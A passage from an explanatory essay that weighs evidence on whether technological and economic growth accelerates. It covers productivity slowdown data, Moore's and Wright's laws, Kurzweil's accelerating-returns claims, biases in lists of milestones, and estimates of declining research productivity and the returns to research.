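Allen gives more weight to prices. British wages were high and coal was cheap, so inventors could profit from machines that saved labour or burned coal. The same machines might have lost money in a country with cheap labour. Economic expansion in the seventeenth century had helped create these conditions by raising wages and developing the coal industry. This is a feedback loop, but it also depended on natural coal deposits. If Allen is right, better knowledge alone would not have produced the same acceleration everywhere.

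Douglass North and Barry Weingast instead emphasise the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which limited the power of the English Crown and made property more secure. A legal change like this could raise growth without feedback from technology. But in the simplest English model, productivity had already risen by 34% between 1600 and 1680, and its growth rate barely changed afterwards. That model gives only a 73% probability, though, that growth began before 1680. Better institutions may still have helped sustain growth.

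Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argue that Atlantic trade enriched merchants, who then fought for secure property rights. Growth therefore improved the conditions for further growth. This link probably weakens once property is secure, because there is less to gain from securing it further.

Oded Galor's theory adds education to Kremer's loop. As Naudé (2026) explains in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, a larger and better-educated population improves technology faster. Faster technological change makes education more valuable, so parents eventually choose to have fewer children and educate them better. The loop can continue for a while as birth rates fall, but people can't keep adding years of schooling forever.

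Naudé thinks the Industrial Revolution had no single cause and needed several conditions at once. If so, a feedback loop between kinds of knowledge might have been necessary but not sufficient. The Industrial Revolution happened only once, so historians can't test whether growth would still have taken off without one of these conditions.

### Steady incomes and slowing productivity

Since the late nineteenth century, the United States has usually been close to the technological frontier. Its income per person has grown by about 2% a year on average, though more slowly since about 2000. If growth were hyperbolic, this rate would have risen, particularly as the number of researchers grew. Productivity growth has declined since the postwar decades, apart from a recovery that began in the mid-1990s and lasted about ten years, and economists call this decline the *productivity slowdown*.

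Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, proposes that productivity grows by a constant amount each year, and argues that the slowdown appears puzzling only because economists expect exponential growth. If US productivity was 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.025 a year since. That was 2.5% growth at first, but only 1.25% after 40 years, when the level had doubled, and 1% after 60 years. Productivity in 2019 was therefore about 2.8 times its 1947 level, whereas steady growth of 2.5% would have raised it almost sixfold.

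Philippon tested the two patterns by forecasting productivity from earlier data. At each date he estimated the recent trend, extended it by either a constant amount (the additive forecast) or a constant percentage (the exponential forecast), and compared the results with actual productivity. For the postwar United States, the typical error 20 years ahead was 6.9% of the average productivity level for the additive forecast and 11.2% for the exponential one. He then simulated 5,000 histories with exponential growth. The additive forecast was more accurate by as wide a margin as in the real ten-year forecasts in only about 2% of the simulations. Among simulations where growth happened to slow down, the share was 4%.

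Additive forecasts also did better in all 23 countries for which he had data from 1890 to 2019. The pattern held even in Taiwan, whose productivity rose fivefold between 1955 and 2017. But additive growth does not explain every slowdown. The yearly gain in the euro area fell by more than half after 1990, from 3.7% to 1.6% of the 1947 US level, and Japan's fell by a similar proportion.

A newer test gives similar results. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) began with a 90% probability that US growth was exponential and updated it according to how well each model predicted productivity ten years ahead. (This is Callum Jones, not the growth theorist Charles Jones.) The probability hardly changed until the 1970s, but by 2022 it had fallen almost to zero, in favour of the additive model. Data from most other countries also favoured the additive model. The paper's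 text lists Ireland as an exception, but its table of forecast errors shows Greece instead. The results for China were unclear because its productivity began to rise quickly only around 1980.

### Jumps between periods of additive growth

Within a single period, additive growth corresponds to a feedback exponent p of 0, but Philippon finds that the yearly gain jumped around 1650, 1830 and 1930. He estimated productivity from British income per person before 1930 and used American productivity afterwards. The growth rates below follow from his figures.

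| Period | Gain each year, if the 1930 level is 100 | Annual growth at the start | Annual growth at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650 to 1830 | 0.105 | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| 1830 to 1930 | 0.46 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 1930 to 2020 | 4.18 | 4.2% | 0.9% |

Philippon links the later two jumps to technologies with many uses, such as electricity and the internal combustion engine. If earlier progress made these technologies possible, progress could accelerate itself over several centuries while slowing down between jumps, much as in Hanson's growth modes. Three jumps are too few to establish such a pattern. The last jump is also smaller than it looks, because the data switch from Britain to the United States at the same date. In the American data alone, the yearly gain rose about three and a half times rather than nine.

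Older records are also a poor test of additive growth. If productivity grows by 2% a decade for 200 years, as in England after 1600, a straight line with the same starting and ending points differs from the exponential curve by only about 2% halfway through. Estimates based on wages and population are too rough to detect such a small difference. Even Robert Solow, who pioneered this kind of measurement, could not have distinguished linear from exponential growth with the American data for 1909 to 1949 that he used in 1957.

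The postwar evidence is much better, but it doesn't prove that p is exactly 0. Jones and colleagues say they can reject strongly accelerating gains, but not every curve that bends slightly upwards. The value of p also depends on whether it is measured for productivity or for output per hour. When productivity rises, businesses invest in more capital, so output per hour rises by about 1.5% for each 1% gain in productivity. If productivity grows additively, with p equal to 0, then p for output per hour is one third. Percentage growth would slow on both measures, but only productivity would follow a straight line.

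Alexey Guzey and his co-authors argue that economists should never use total factor productivity to measure innovation. A recession, for example, can lower total factor productivity even though no knowledge has been lost. Changes in the quality of goods can also be hard to measure. These are good reasons not to equate productivity with knowledge, but they don't show that knowledge grew exponentially.

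Philippon goes too far in concluding that existing knowledge has no effect on the yearly gain (β = 1 in the growth models), because his test leaves out the number of researchers. If research effort rose tenfold while US productivity rose 2.8-fold, and each extra researcher was as useful as the last, β would have to be about 3.2 for the yearly gain to stay constant. The returns to research would then be about 0.3, far below the threshold of 1 for machine researchers. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that additive growth does not solve the puzzle of falling research productivity.

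The slowdown may also have causes outside research. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) found that US firms' patents per unit of research had risen, and that productivity still tended to grow faster at firms whose patents grew faster. But the average productivity growth left over after accounting for patents had declined. Patents vary greatly in value, but this result makes it harder to blame the whole slowdown on a shortage of ideas.

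### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Productivity growth is one of several signs that might indicate approaching explosive economic growth. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) examined whether rapid progress in computing and AI could push the economy past a point after which growth accelerates sharply.

In the simulation described in Hanson's post *Failed Singularity Model*, the number of workers stays constant while technology makes capital 10% more effective each year. The elasticity of substitution between workers and information capital, such as computers and software, is 1.25, so machines can replace people fairly easily. As machines improve, they do more of the work, and a larger share of income goes to their owners. Investment then adds more of the most important input, so growth accelerates. The feedback runs through saving and investment rather than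 discovery, because the rate of innovation never changes.

The model led Nordhaus to six predictions, which the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises.

| If a singularity were approaching | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth should rise | It was falling |
| Capital's share of income should approach 100% | It was rising, but would take about a century |
| Capital goods should rapidly become cheaper | Outside computing, their prices were falling slowly |
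| Capital should grow faster than output | It was growing slightly more slowly |
| Information technology should come to dominate the capital stock | Its share was rising, but would take more than a century |
| Wage growth should rise | It was falling |

Four of the six predictions failed, and the other two were coming true only slowly. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was unlikely before 2100. The rising capital share could also reflect less competition between firms, so it is weaker support than it seems. The failures are more informative, but they count only against an explosion that is already visible across the economy. An explosion could still start in an industry too small to affect national figures, as one of Hanson's growth modes could.

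Later data have not reversed the first result. In Jones and colleagues' estimates, which run to 2022, the trend rate of US productivity growth has fallen since the 1970s. Output per hour in American businesses grew by more than 2% in 2024, faster than its average in the 2010s. But it had grown by close to 3% a year in the decade after 1995, when businesses were adopting the internet, and growth later slowed.

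## Performance curves and lists of milestones

Performance curves can show acceleration in a single technology, even if its industry is too small to affect national productivity. They also make the technology level A easier to define, in units such as watts per dollar or calculations per second.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later the head of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a given area of chip would double every year. In 1975 he revised this to every two years. Researchers now apply the name "Moore's law" to any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

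c = c₀·e^(−bt)

Here c is the cost of one unit after t years, c₀ is the starting cost and b is the rate of decline. The number of units that a dollar buys, A, grows exponentially.

Theodore Wright had proposed a different rule in 1936, after studying the cost of building aeroplanes. In Wright's law, cost depends on Q, the number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

c = c₁·Q^(−w)

If w is 0.415, every doubling of Q cuts the cost by a quarter. The usual explanation is that people learn by doing. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright himself considered only better manufacturing of a fixed design, although later researchers applied his law to technologies whose designs also changed.

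Moore's law makes progress depend on the calendar, and Wright's law makes it depend on experience. A record of falling costs usually fits both. Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply Beyond Transistors* credits the explanation to Devendra Sahal, a political scientist who published it in 1979. Suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially, so Q = Q₀·e^(gt). Putting this into Wright's law gives

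c = c₁·Q₀^(−w)·e^(−wgt)

This is Moore's law with b = w·g. For example, if production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by a quarter, the cost falls by about 9% a year. The two laws differ only when the growth rate of production changes. If production started doubling every 18 months, Wright's law would predict a fall of about 17% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 9%.

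If Wright's law is right, steady progress has depended on ever-growing production. A factory that makes the same number of units every year doubles its total after one more year, then two, then four, so its costs fall ever more slowly. Cheaper goods usually sell better, which brings more experience and lowers costs again. But with w at 0.415, this loop accelerates by itself only if a 1% fall in price raises yearly sales by more than 2.4%. If buyers respond more weakly, something else must also raise demand, such as rising incomes.

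### Forecasting tests

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared the two laws using 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and beer, each with 10 to 39 years of data on cost and production. The researchers used *hindcasting*, which means fitting each law only to data from before a past date and then forecasting the costs that followed.

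Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that represents savings from large factories, based only on each year's production, was worse at short-range forecasts. A rule that combined Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, so Sahal's derivation explains why the two main laws performed similarly. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law forecast too much progress, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount.

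The forecasts were useful but far from exact. On a logarithmic scale, the square root of the typical error grew by about 0.025 for each extra year of forecasting. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues expected solar electricity for homes to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they expected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used a different version of Moore's law. They assumed that each year's change in cost is a constant trend plus a random shock with lasting effects. A forecast therefore starts from the latest cost instead of returning to an old trend line. They collected data on 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. The table gives some of the average rates they estimated.

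| Technology | Years of data | Average change in cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −57% |
| Hard drives | 20 | −44% |
| Transistors | 38 | −39% |
| Solar panels | 34 | −10% |
| Cars (US) | 21 | −8% |
| Beer (Japan) | 18 | −3% |
| Crude oil (excluded) | 23 | No clear trend |

Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on six years of data. Under their model, errors grow partly because shocks accumulate and partly because a few years of data give only a rough estimate of the trend. A forecast 20 years ahead should typically miss by about ten times as much as a forecast one year ahead. The actual errors grew at close to the predicted rate.

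These tests also show whether improvement sped up. If it had, forecasts based on recent trends would have been too pessimistic, especially over long periods. But in forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress was slightly slower than predicted, although few of the series were long enough to test this. Forecasts also became more accurate as Farmer and Lafond used more past data, up to 16 years, as they should if each technology improves at a fairly constant rate. Nagy and colleagues also found a strong tendency towards constant exponential rates.

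Both studies are therefore evidence against a general acceleration within individual technologies over a few decades. They can't rule out a slower acceleration, because most of the series were short and many of the chemical series ended by 1972. Leaving out technologies that didn't improve also makes progress look more dependable than it was. The inflation-adjusted price of coal rose and fell by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no lasting trend.

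### Longer records of computing

Information technology has much longer records, and they look different. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) covers six measures of how much information people could store, transmit or process, either in total or per dollar. Five of them go back to the nineteenth century. The data include only record-breaking devices, from punch cards and mechanical calculators to optical disks and supercomputers.

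In all six cases they rejected constant exponential growth, because doubling times had shortened. They then compared three faster curves: a hyperbola, a double exponential, and two exponential periods with a sudden change between them. The last scored slightly better than the hyperbola on five measures, but the differences were too small to show which curve was best. The dates at which the hyperbolas reached infinity were too uncertain to be useful.

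The choice between a sudden change and a hyperbola matters because a sudden change could have come from a single invention or a war, while a hyperbola suggests a continuing feedback loop. Nagy and colleagues quote the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that people can tell almost any story by deciding afterwards where one period ends and the next begins. They used a statistical procedure to choose the date instead, but didn't treat the result as evidence of a technological revolution.

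William Nordhaus, who later tested for an approaching economic singularity, found a clear break in the growth of computing performance in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). He compared 253 devices with a person working by hand. One unit of computing power is roughly the ability to add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds. By the start of the twenty-first century, performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the measure.

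Most of this improvement came after about 1940. In *The Progress of Computing*, Nordhaus (2001) estimated that efficiency had risen perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War, or about 2% a year. Computing power then grew by an average of 55% a year until 2001. In the 2002 version of the paper, Nordhaus puts average growth since 1900 at 30 to 35% a year, which is too high for the earlier period and too low for the later one.

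Nordhaus measured early machines mainly by how fast they could add, and used broader measures for machines built from about 1944. The switch could have created a false jump in measured performance at that date, but it is unlikely to explain the six decades of much faster growth that followed. Growth also sped up at about the time electrical relays and vacuum tubes replaced mechanical parts. His record therefore looks more like one large change in the growth rate than a gradual acceleration.

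### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the futurist Ray Kurzweil (2001) sees the same history as part of a universal pattern. He argues that evolution and technology both use the products of one stage to create the next, so progress speeds up. He says a second source of acceleration is that people invest more in improving a technology as it becomes more useful.

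Kurzweil accepts that any single method eventually stops improving. Its performance follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. He expects a new method to take over before progress stops. He counts five methods in computing: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and another method to take over.

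Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy on 49 famous machines. The number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He concluded that growth was double-exponential.

He explained the mathematics in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. If A stands for knowledge of how to build computers, he assumes that better knowledge gives proportionately faster computers, which in turn add proportionately more knowledge. This makes dA/dt proportional to A, so p is 1 and growth is only exponential. To obtain faster growth, he adds the resources devoted to computing, N:

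dA/dt = k·N·A

He assumes that N grows exponentially. A's growth rate, k·N, then also grows exponentially, so A follows a double exponential. But this acceleration comes entirely from the growth in spending, N. If spending stopped rising, A would grow at a constant rate, so the equation does not describe self-sustaining acceleration.

Kurzweil could plausibly reply that success in computing attracts the extra money, which would make N part of the loop. But if N rose in proportion to A, dA/dt would be proportional to A² and progress would reach infinity at a finite date, a result he rejects. A double exponential requires a much weaker link, with N rising only as the logarithm of A. He argues separately for a similar formula, on the grounds that a network's value to each user grows with the logarithm of its size, but he doesn't measure this effect in computing research.

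### Testing the law

Kurzweil and Nordhaus disagree most about the early record. Kurzweil's three-year doubling time implies a thousandfold improvement between 1910 and 1940, while Nordhaus estimated only a roughly tenfold improvement over the whole century before World War II. They used different machines and measures, but if Nordhaus is closer to the truth, much of the early acceleration on Kurzweil's graph disappears.

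Later progress is a fairer test of Kurzweil's curve, because he published it in advance. In his appendix, he predicted that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second by about 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4080 graphics card, which went on sale in late 2022 for about $1,200, can perform roughly 5 × 10^13 standard calculations per second, less than a hundredth of what he predicted. The card is faster at the less precise arithmetic that many AI programs use, but it still falls short of his prediction.

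The curve gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second for 2000. Growth from there to the graphics card is around 50% a year, close to Nordhaus's average for 1940 to 2001. The comparison is rough, since a graphics card is only part of a computer and is much better at some tasks than others. But it suggests that computing kept improving very quickly without the continued acceleration that Kurzweil predicted.

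Some parts of computing have stopped following the old trend. Processor clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes per second, levelled off around 2000 because faster chips produced too much heat. Manufacturers instead put several processors on each chip, so total performance kept rising. This shift supports Kurzweil's claim that a new method can take over from an exhausted one. But the claim also makes his law hard to refute, because a defender can treat any technology that levels off as one stage of a broader technology.

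The law is easier to test on a broad function that people want, whatever method provides it. Passenger travel across the Atlantic moved from sailing ships to steamships and then to aircraft, but has become slower since 2003, when airlines retired the supersonic Concorde. Its speed was technically possible, but passenger numbers had fallen and maintenance costs had risen. Nuclear power also had decades of investment and experience, yet Farmer and Lafond report that the cost of its electricity generally rose two- or threefold. In both cases, no better method arrived in time to sustain progress.

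MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* cites writers who claim that medicine is now largely an information technology and will therefore improve exponentially. This doesn't follow, because even within computing, one measure can level off, as clock speed did, while another continues to rise.

Kurzweil also applies his law to progress as a whole, which he says doubles in speed every decade. At that pace, the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He gives no unit for this progress, so nobody can check the figure as they can check the speed of a computer. *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* argues that his claims become absurd if taken literally. In a version it describes, progress doubles in 14 years and then again in seven. If the intervals kept halving, infinitely many doublings would fit into 28 years, which would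 be the kind of singularity Kurzweil says he doesn't expect.

### Sudden jumps

Progress can also come in jumps too abrupt to fit any of these curves. The research group AI Impacts looked for such jumps to judge whether AI might advance suddenly. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. If ships had been getting one metre longer each year and a new ship was 30 metres longer than any other, that would be a jump of about 30 years.

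By 2020, AI Impacts had studied 37 trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that ten events clearly brought more than a century's worth of progress at once on at least one measure, and another five clearly brought between ten and a hundred years' worth. The speed of passenger travel across the Atlantic jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress at least seven times, including two jumps of more than a hundred years' worth.

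Some famous inventions made less difference than one might expect. AI Impacts found that penicillin did not put the decline in American syphilis deaths even ten years ahead of its previous trend. A major discovery can change how people solve a problem without suddenly changing the result, especially if it spreads slowly or other methods were already working.

The number of large jumps doesn't show how common they are, because the researchers mainly investigated cases that someone had already suggested might be discontinuous. *A prior for technological discontinuities* looked at a broader set of 50 technologies, found 12 that seemed to have had a big jump, and assumed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That gives about four in 50, which the author thinks may still be too high.

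Measuring jumps in years of prior progress also makes them look larger where progress was slow. A sudden improvement of 20% represents about 180 years of progress in a technology that had been improving by 0.1% a year, but only five months in one that had been improving by 55%. A jump also isn't an acceleration if growth then returns to its earlier rate, because the jump has raised the level of technology without making further progress faster. Large jumps show that progress doesn't always follow a smooth curve, but they are evidence of a feedback loop only if one advance helped to cause the next.

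### Lists of milestones

Performance curves cover at most a couple of centuries. To go further back, some writers list major events and measure the time between them. Kurzweil's account begins with the first cells and continues through the Cambrian explosion, the appearance of humans, and inventions such as fire and the wheel. Early steps took billions of years, the first technologies took tens of thousands, and by AD 1000 a major change took a century or two. By 2001, he writes, such changes took only a few years.

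In 2002 the physicist Theodore Modis combined 13 lists of major events from different sources. He treated the events as equally important, so a shorter gap between two of them meant faster change. Unlike Kurzweil, he thought an S-shaped curve fitted best and concluded that the rate of change had already reached its peak.

Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, analysed a series from Kurzweil's book that runs from the formation of our galaxy to the decoding of DNA, and found that a simple mathematical curve fits it extremely well. Leonid Grinin and his co-authors, including Korotayev, studied technology alone. They divided the past 40,000 years into eras and phases based on how people produced goods, and then measured how often one phase gave way to the next. Their result has the same form as von Foerster's population curve:

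transitions per year = C/(t₀ − t)

Here t is the date, C is a constant and t₀ is the year in which the rate becomes infinite. The curve accounts for 99% of the variation in the rate (R² = 0.99). Using only past transitions, they found a t₀ of 2018. Adding transitions they expect in the future moved t₀ to 2106.

### How a list can create its own acceleration

An accelerating curve can fit a list of milestones almost perfectly even if progress never sped up. The most obvious reason is that people know more about recent events. Old tools of wood or fibre have mostly rotted, and nobody recorded the names of early inventors. Recent inventions also seem more important to people who still use them.

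Suppose that people made one important invention every century for 40,000 years, and that a historian lists every invention from the last century, half of those from the century before, a third of those from the century before that, and so on. On average, the list will contain 2.9 inventions from the last thousand years, 2.3 from the nine thousand years before that, and 1.4 from the earliest thirty thousand, so the rate of invention will appear to have risen more than sixtyfold even though it never changed.

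In this example the apparent rate is proportional to 1/(T − t), where T is the year the historian makes the list. This is Grinin's equation, with the singularity at the time of writing. The actual study appeared in 2020, and its historical data gave a singularity in 2018. A bias towards recent events would produce this result, but so would a real hyperbola near its singularity. Both would fit the equation well, so the R² of 0.99 isn't evidence for one over the other.

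Kurzweil himself says that people's memories are "dominated by our very recent experience". He uses this to explain why they underestimate future change, but the same tendency would also lead them to put too many recent events on a list of milestones.

The choice of categories can have a similar effect. Nordhaus divides the history of computing into seven stages, four of which (relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors) began between 1939 and 1971. Counting these separately gives four milestones in 32 years, but grouping them as "automatic computers" gives one. Historians could also split the control of fire into finding it, keeping it alight, making it and cooking with it, but they usually count it once. Kurzweil's list also includes both the first cells and the World Wide Web, and no common scale can show that these were equally important steps.

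Defenders reply that the pattern doesn't depend on one person's choices. Kurzweil compared lists from many sources, and they showed a similar acceleration. Grinin and his co-authors based their transitions on a theory of production rather than on a popular list of great inventions. They note that other studies also tend to put the singularity in the first half of the twenty-first century. World population estimates followed a similar curve until the 1960s, and they don't depend on anyone's choice of inventions.

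The agreement between lists is weaker support than it seems, because their compilers lived at about the same time and learned much the same history, so they could all share the same bias. A theory of production can leave less room for choice, but deciding where each phase begins still takes judgment. The population record is more independent, but its early figures are too rough to show a smooth hyperbola.

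Not all defenders expect an explosion. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Korotayev (2018) thinks the singularity date more likely marks the point after which the pace of change will begin to slow. Grinin and his co-authors see signs that progress has slowed since the 1960s or 1970s. They expect it to accelerate again between the 2030s and the 2070s, partly in response to ageing populations, and then to slow around the end of the century.

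Older lists of milestones could help show whether the curve comes from a bias towards recent events or from real acceleration. If it comes from the bias, a list from 1800 should give a singularity near 1800, and a list from 1900 should give one near 1900. If technology has followed a single hyperbola, both lists should give roughly the same date in the twenty-first century.

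## Research effort and what it yields

Milestones and falling costs show what research achieved but not how much work it took, so historians and economists have also tried to measure research effort.

### The growth of scientific publishing

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed in the mid-twentieth century that science grows exponentially, because the larger it is, the faster it expands. Later studies found that the number of scientific papers doubles about every 15 years. At that pace, half of all papers ever published have appeared in the last 15 years. In 1963 Price added that this growth would eventually level off, following an S-shaped curve, because society has only so many people and so much money for research.

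Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, fitted growth curves to four databases of publications, the longest of which goes back to 1665. They used statistical estimates to fill in the early years missing from the other databases, so their results are less certain further back. Over the whole period up to 2018, the total number of publications grew by 4.1% a year, doubling every 17.3 years. An S-shaped curve fitted worse than a single exponential for all publications together, but slightly better for the physical and technical sciences alone. A series of four or five exponential periods with different growth rates fitted far better than either. The researchers link these periods to events such as industrialisation and the Second World War.

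In *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann and Mutz (2014) had earlier counted the works that modern papers cite, and found a much sharper acceleration. Growth was less than 1% a year in the first of three periods and tripled in each of the next two. But scientists cite recent work more often than old work, and the count leaves out any work that modern papers don't cite. The number of cited works would therefore rise towards the present even if scientists had always published at the same rate, just as lists of milestones can create an apparent acceleration.

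Even an accurate count of papers measures effort as much as knowledge. If every scientist writes two papers a year, doubling the number of scientists doubles the number of papers, whether or not the new papers contain anything important. Scientists can also split one result into three papers. In Britain, publications have grown slightly faster than the money value of national output. Bornmann and colleagues did not adjust that value for inflation, so papers have outpaced real output by a wider margin. Some economists use medical papers to measure research effort rather than its results.

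### How to measure research productivity

The best-known study of research effort is Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2020. It divides the growth rate of technology by the amount of research behind it:

research productivity = (growth rate of A) / (number of effective researchers)

The number of effective researchers is total research spending divided by the average earnings of college-educated men. A laboratory that spends $10 million a year when these men earn $100,000 counts as 100 effective researchers, even if half the money goes to equipment.

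Dividing by earnings matters because research gets more expensive as a country gets richer. Suppose a country's income doubles and it still spends 3% of that income on research. Its research budget doubles, but salaries double too, so it can hire only as many researchers as before.

If research productivity were constant, as in Romer's model, a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing exponentially. Bloom and colleagues tested this prediction. They treat an idea as a fixed percentage improvement in technology, and admit that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

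### Computer chips

Chips are the clearest case because their density has grown steadily. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a continuous growth rate of about 35% a year. Over the same period, the number of effective researchers rose 18-fold. A research force the size of the one in 1971 therefore produced 35 percentage points of annual growth in 1971 but less than two points in 2014. If each effective researcher had remained as productive as in 1971, the 2014 workforce would have doubled density every 41 days.

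The Jones equation from the growth models gives a rough estimate of how transistor density would have grown without the extra researchers. From 1971 to 2014, density rose about three-million-fold while research productivity fell 18-fold, which gives a β of about 0.19 if λ is 1. With research effort fixed at its 1971 level, each doubling would have taken 14% longer than the one before. By 2014, density would have risen about 1,100-fold, and the next doubling would have taken about eight years.

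The 18-fold figure depends on which research is included. When Bloom and colleagues counted only the share of each firm's research that its patents linked to semiconductors, the fall was eightfold. One of their broader measures gave a 26-fold fall. For Intel alone, the fall was 347-fold, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so this figure mostly reflects the company's growth.

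Progress in other fields, such as materials science, may also have helped chipmakers. This would make chip research look more productive than it was, so it can't explain the decline unless the outside help was greater in the early years. Bloom and colleagues know of no evidence that it was.

### Crops, medicine and firms

American yields per acre of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5% a year. Between 1969 and 2009, research effort on better corn seed rose 23-fold and its productivity fell 52-fold. If research on pests and weeds is included, effort rose about fivefold and productivity fell 12-fold. Soybeans and wheat show the same pattern. Cotton is an exception, because its research productivity fell for seed research alone but rose by 1.3% a year when pest and weed research is included.

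American life expectancy has risen linearly rather than exponentially since 1950, by about 1.8 years per decade. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues therefore asked whether a fixed amount of research kept saving the same number of years of life, which is an easier test to pass than constant percentage growth.

Medical research mostly failed even this easier test. Each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one year in 2006. Cancer research had become more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, however, so discovery in a field may get easier before it gets harder. From 1975 to 2006, the productivity of cancer research fell 4.8-fold if effort is measured by clinical trials alone, but only 1.2-fold if it is measured by all papers on cancer.

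Research effort on new drugs rose ninefold after 1970, while the number approved each year in the United States showed little trend. Research productivity fell 11-fold by 2007, then partly recovered to about a fifth of its 1970 level by 2014.

Bloom and colleagues also looked at companies listed on American stock exchanges, in case these fields were unusual. Among 469 firms they could follow for three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold on average, while sales growth per unit of effort fell 9.2-fold. This is weaker evidence than the records for chips or crops. Companies usually grow fastest when young, so a firm's sales growth can slow as it ages even if ideas are no harder to find.

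### The economy as a whole

Research could become less productive in every existing field without slowing the economy, if people kept opening new fields. Steam power gave way to electricity, and semiconductors and gene editing came later. Figures for the whole economy should include the benefits of new fields.

In the American economy as a whole, research productivity has declined more slowly than it has for chips, but for longer. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold while the growth of total factor productivity fell by somewhat less than half. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold. At that rate of decline, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

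One remaining loophole is that nearly all of the extra researchers may have gone into improving existing products, while a constant number kept opening new fields as productively as ever. Bloom and colleagues think this is unlikely when the population is growing. In 2025 Philippe Aghion and three co-authors proposed a model in which new fields sustain growth. According to the abstract in New Economics Papers (2026), established firms in the model improve a technology until they run out of ideas, and are then replaced by newcomers whose technologies have more room for improvement. The model shows how an economy could avoid stagnation, but growth in it is constant, so it gives no reason to expect acceleration.

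### Converting the estimates into returns

The figures for research productivity also yield estimates of the returns to research, λ/β. When technology grows steadily, λ/β is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. For chips this is 35% divided by 6.8%, or about 5. More duplicated effort would mean a lower λ, but the estimate of β would fall in the same proportion, leaving the ratio unchanged.

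The table uses the β values from the 2017 working paper, which assume that λ is 1. An automated loop, in which a 1% gain in technology provides 1% more researchers, accelerates when returns exceed 1.

| Field | Change in research productivity per year | β | Returns to research (λ/β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Listed firms, by market value | −9.2% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Listed firms, by sales | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
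| Listed firms, by employment | −14.5% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Cotton seed | −3.4% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Whole US economy | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Soybean seed | −7.3% | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| Wheat seed | −6.1% | 6.8 | 0.15 |
| Corn seed | −9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 |

Chips are well above the threshold, listed firms are close to it, and crops and the whole economy are far below. For chips, the industry-wide measures of research give returns between about 4.6 and 7.3, and even Intel's figures give 2.6. Including research on pests and weeds raises the returns for corn, soybeans and wheat to between 0.2 and 0.3. Cotton has no meaningful ratio on that measure because its research productivity rose. The table omits medicine because its results are not expressed as percentage growth.

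The table shows that research productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy, even though each 1% of improvement in chips made further improvement only slightly harder. Research productivity fell quickly because chip density grew so fast, not because the industry was running out of ideas unusually soon.

With research effort fixed, the feedback exponent p is 1 − β, or about 0.8 for chips and −2.4 for the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite this research as evidence that the exponent is "well below 1" in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. That is true of crops, but chips come much closer to sustaining exponential growth with fixed research effort.

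### Baselines, delays and talent

One objection is that nobody should have expected a fixed number of researchers to produce exponential growth. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* notes that chips had become about 32 million times denser after 25 doublings. It describes as unsurprising that the next doubling, from 32 million to 64 million, should take 25 times as many researchers as the first.

This is a fair criticism of the word "harder". By Bloom and colleagues' figures, a chip researcher in 2014 added roughly 165,000 times as much density in a year as one in 1971. Existing knowledge had made researchers far more productive in absolute terms. But the dispute about runaway progress is about percentage growth, so exponential growth is the right baseline. If fixed research effort can't keep a technology growing at a constant percentage rate, it can't make that rate rise either.

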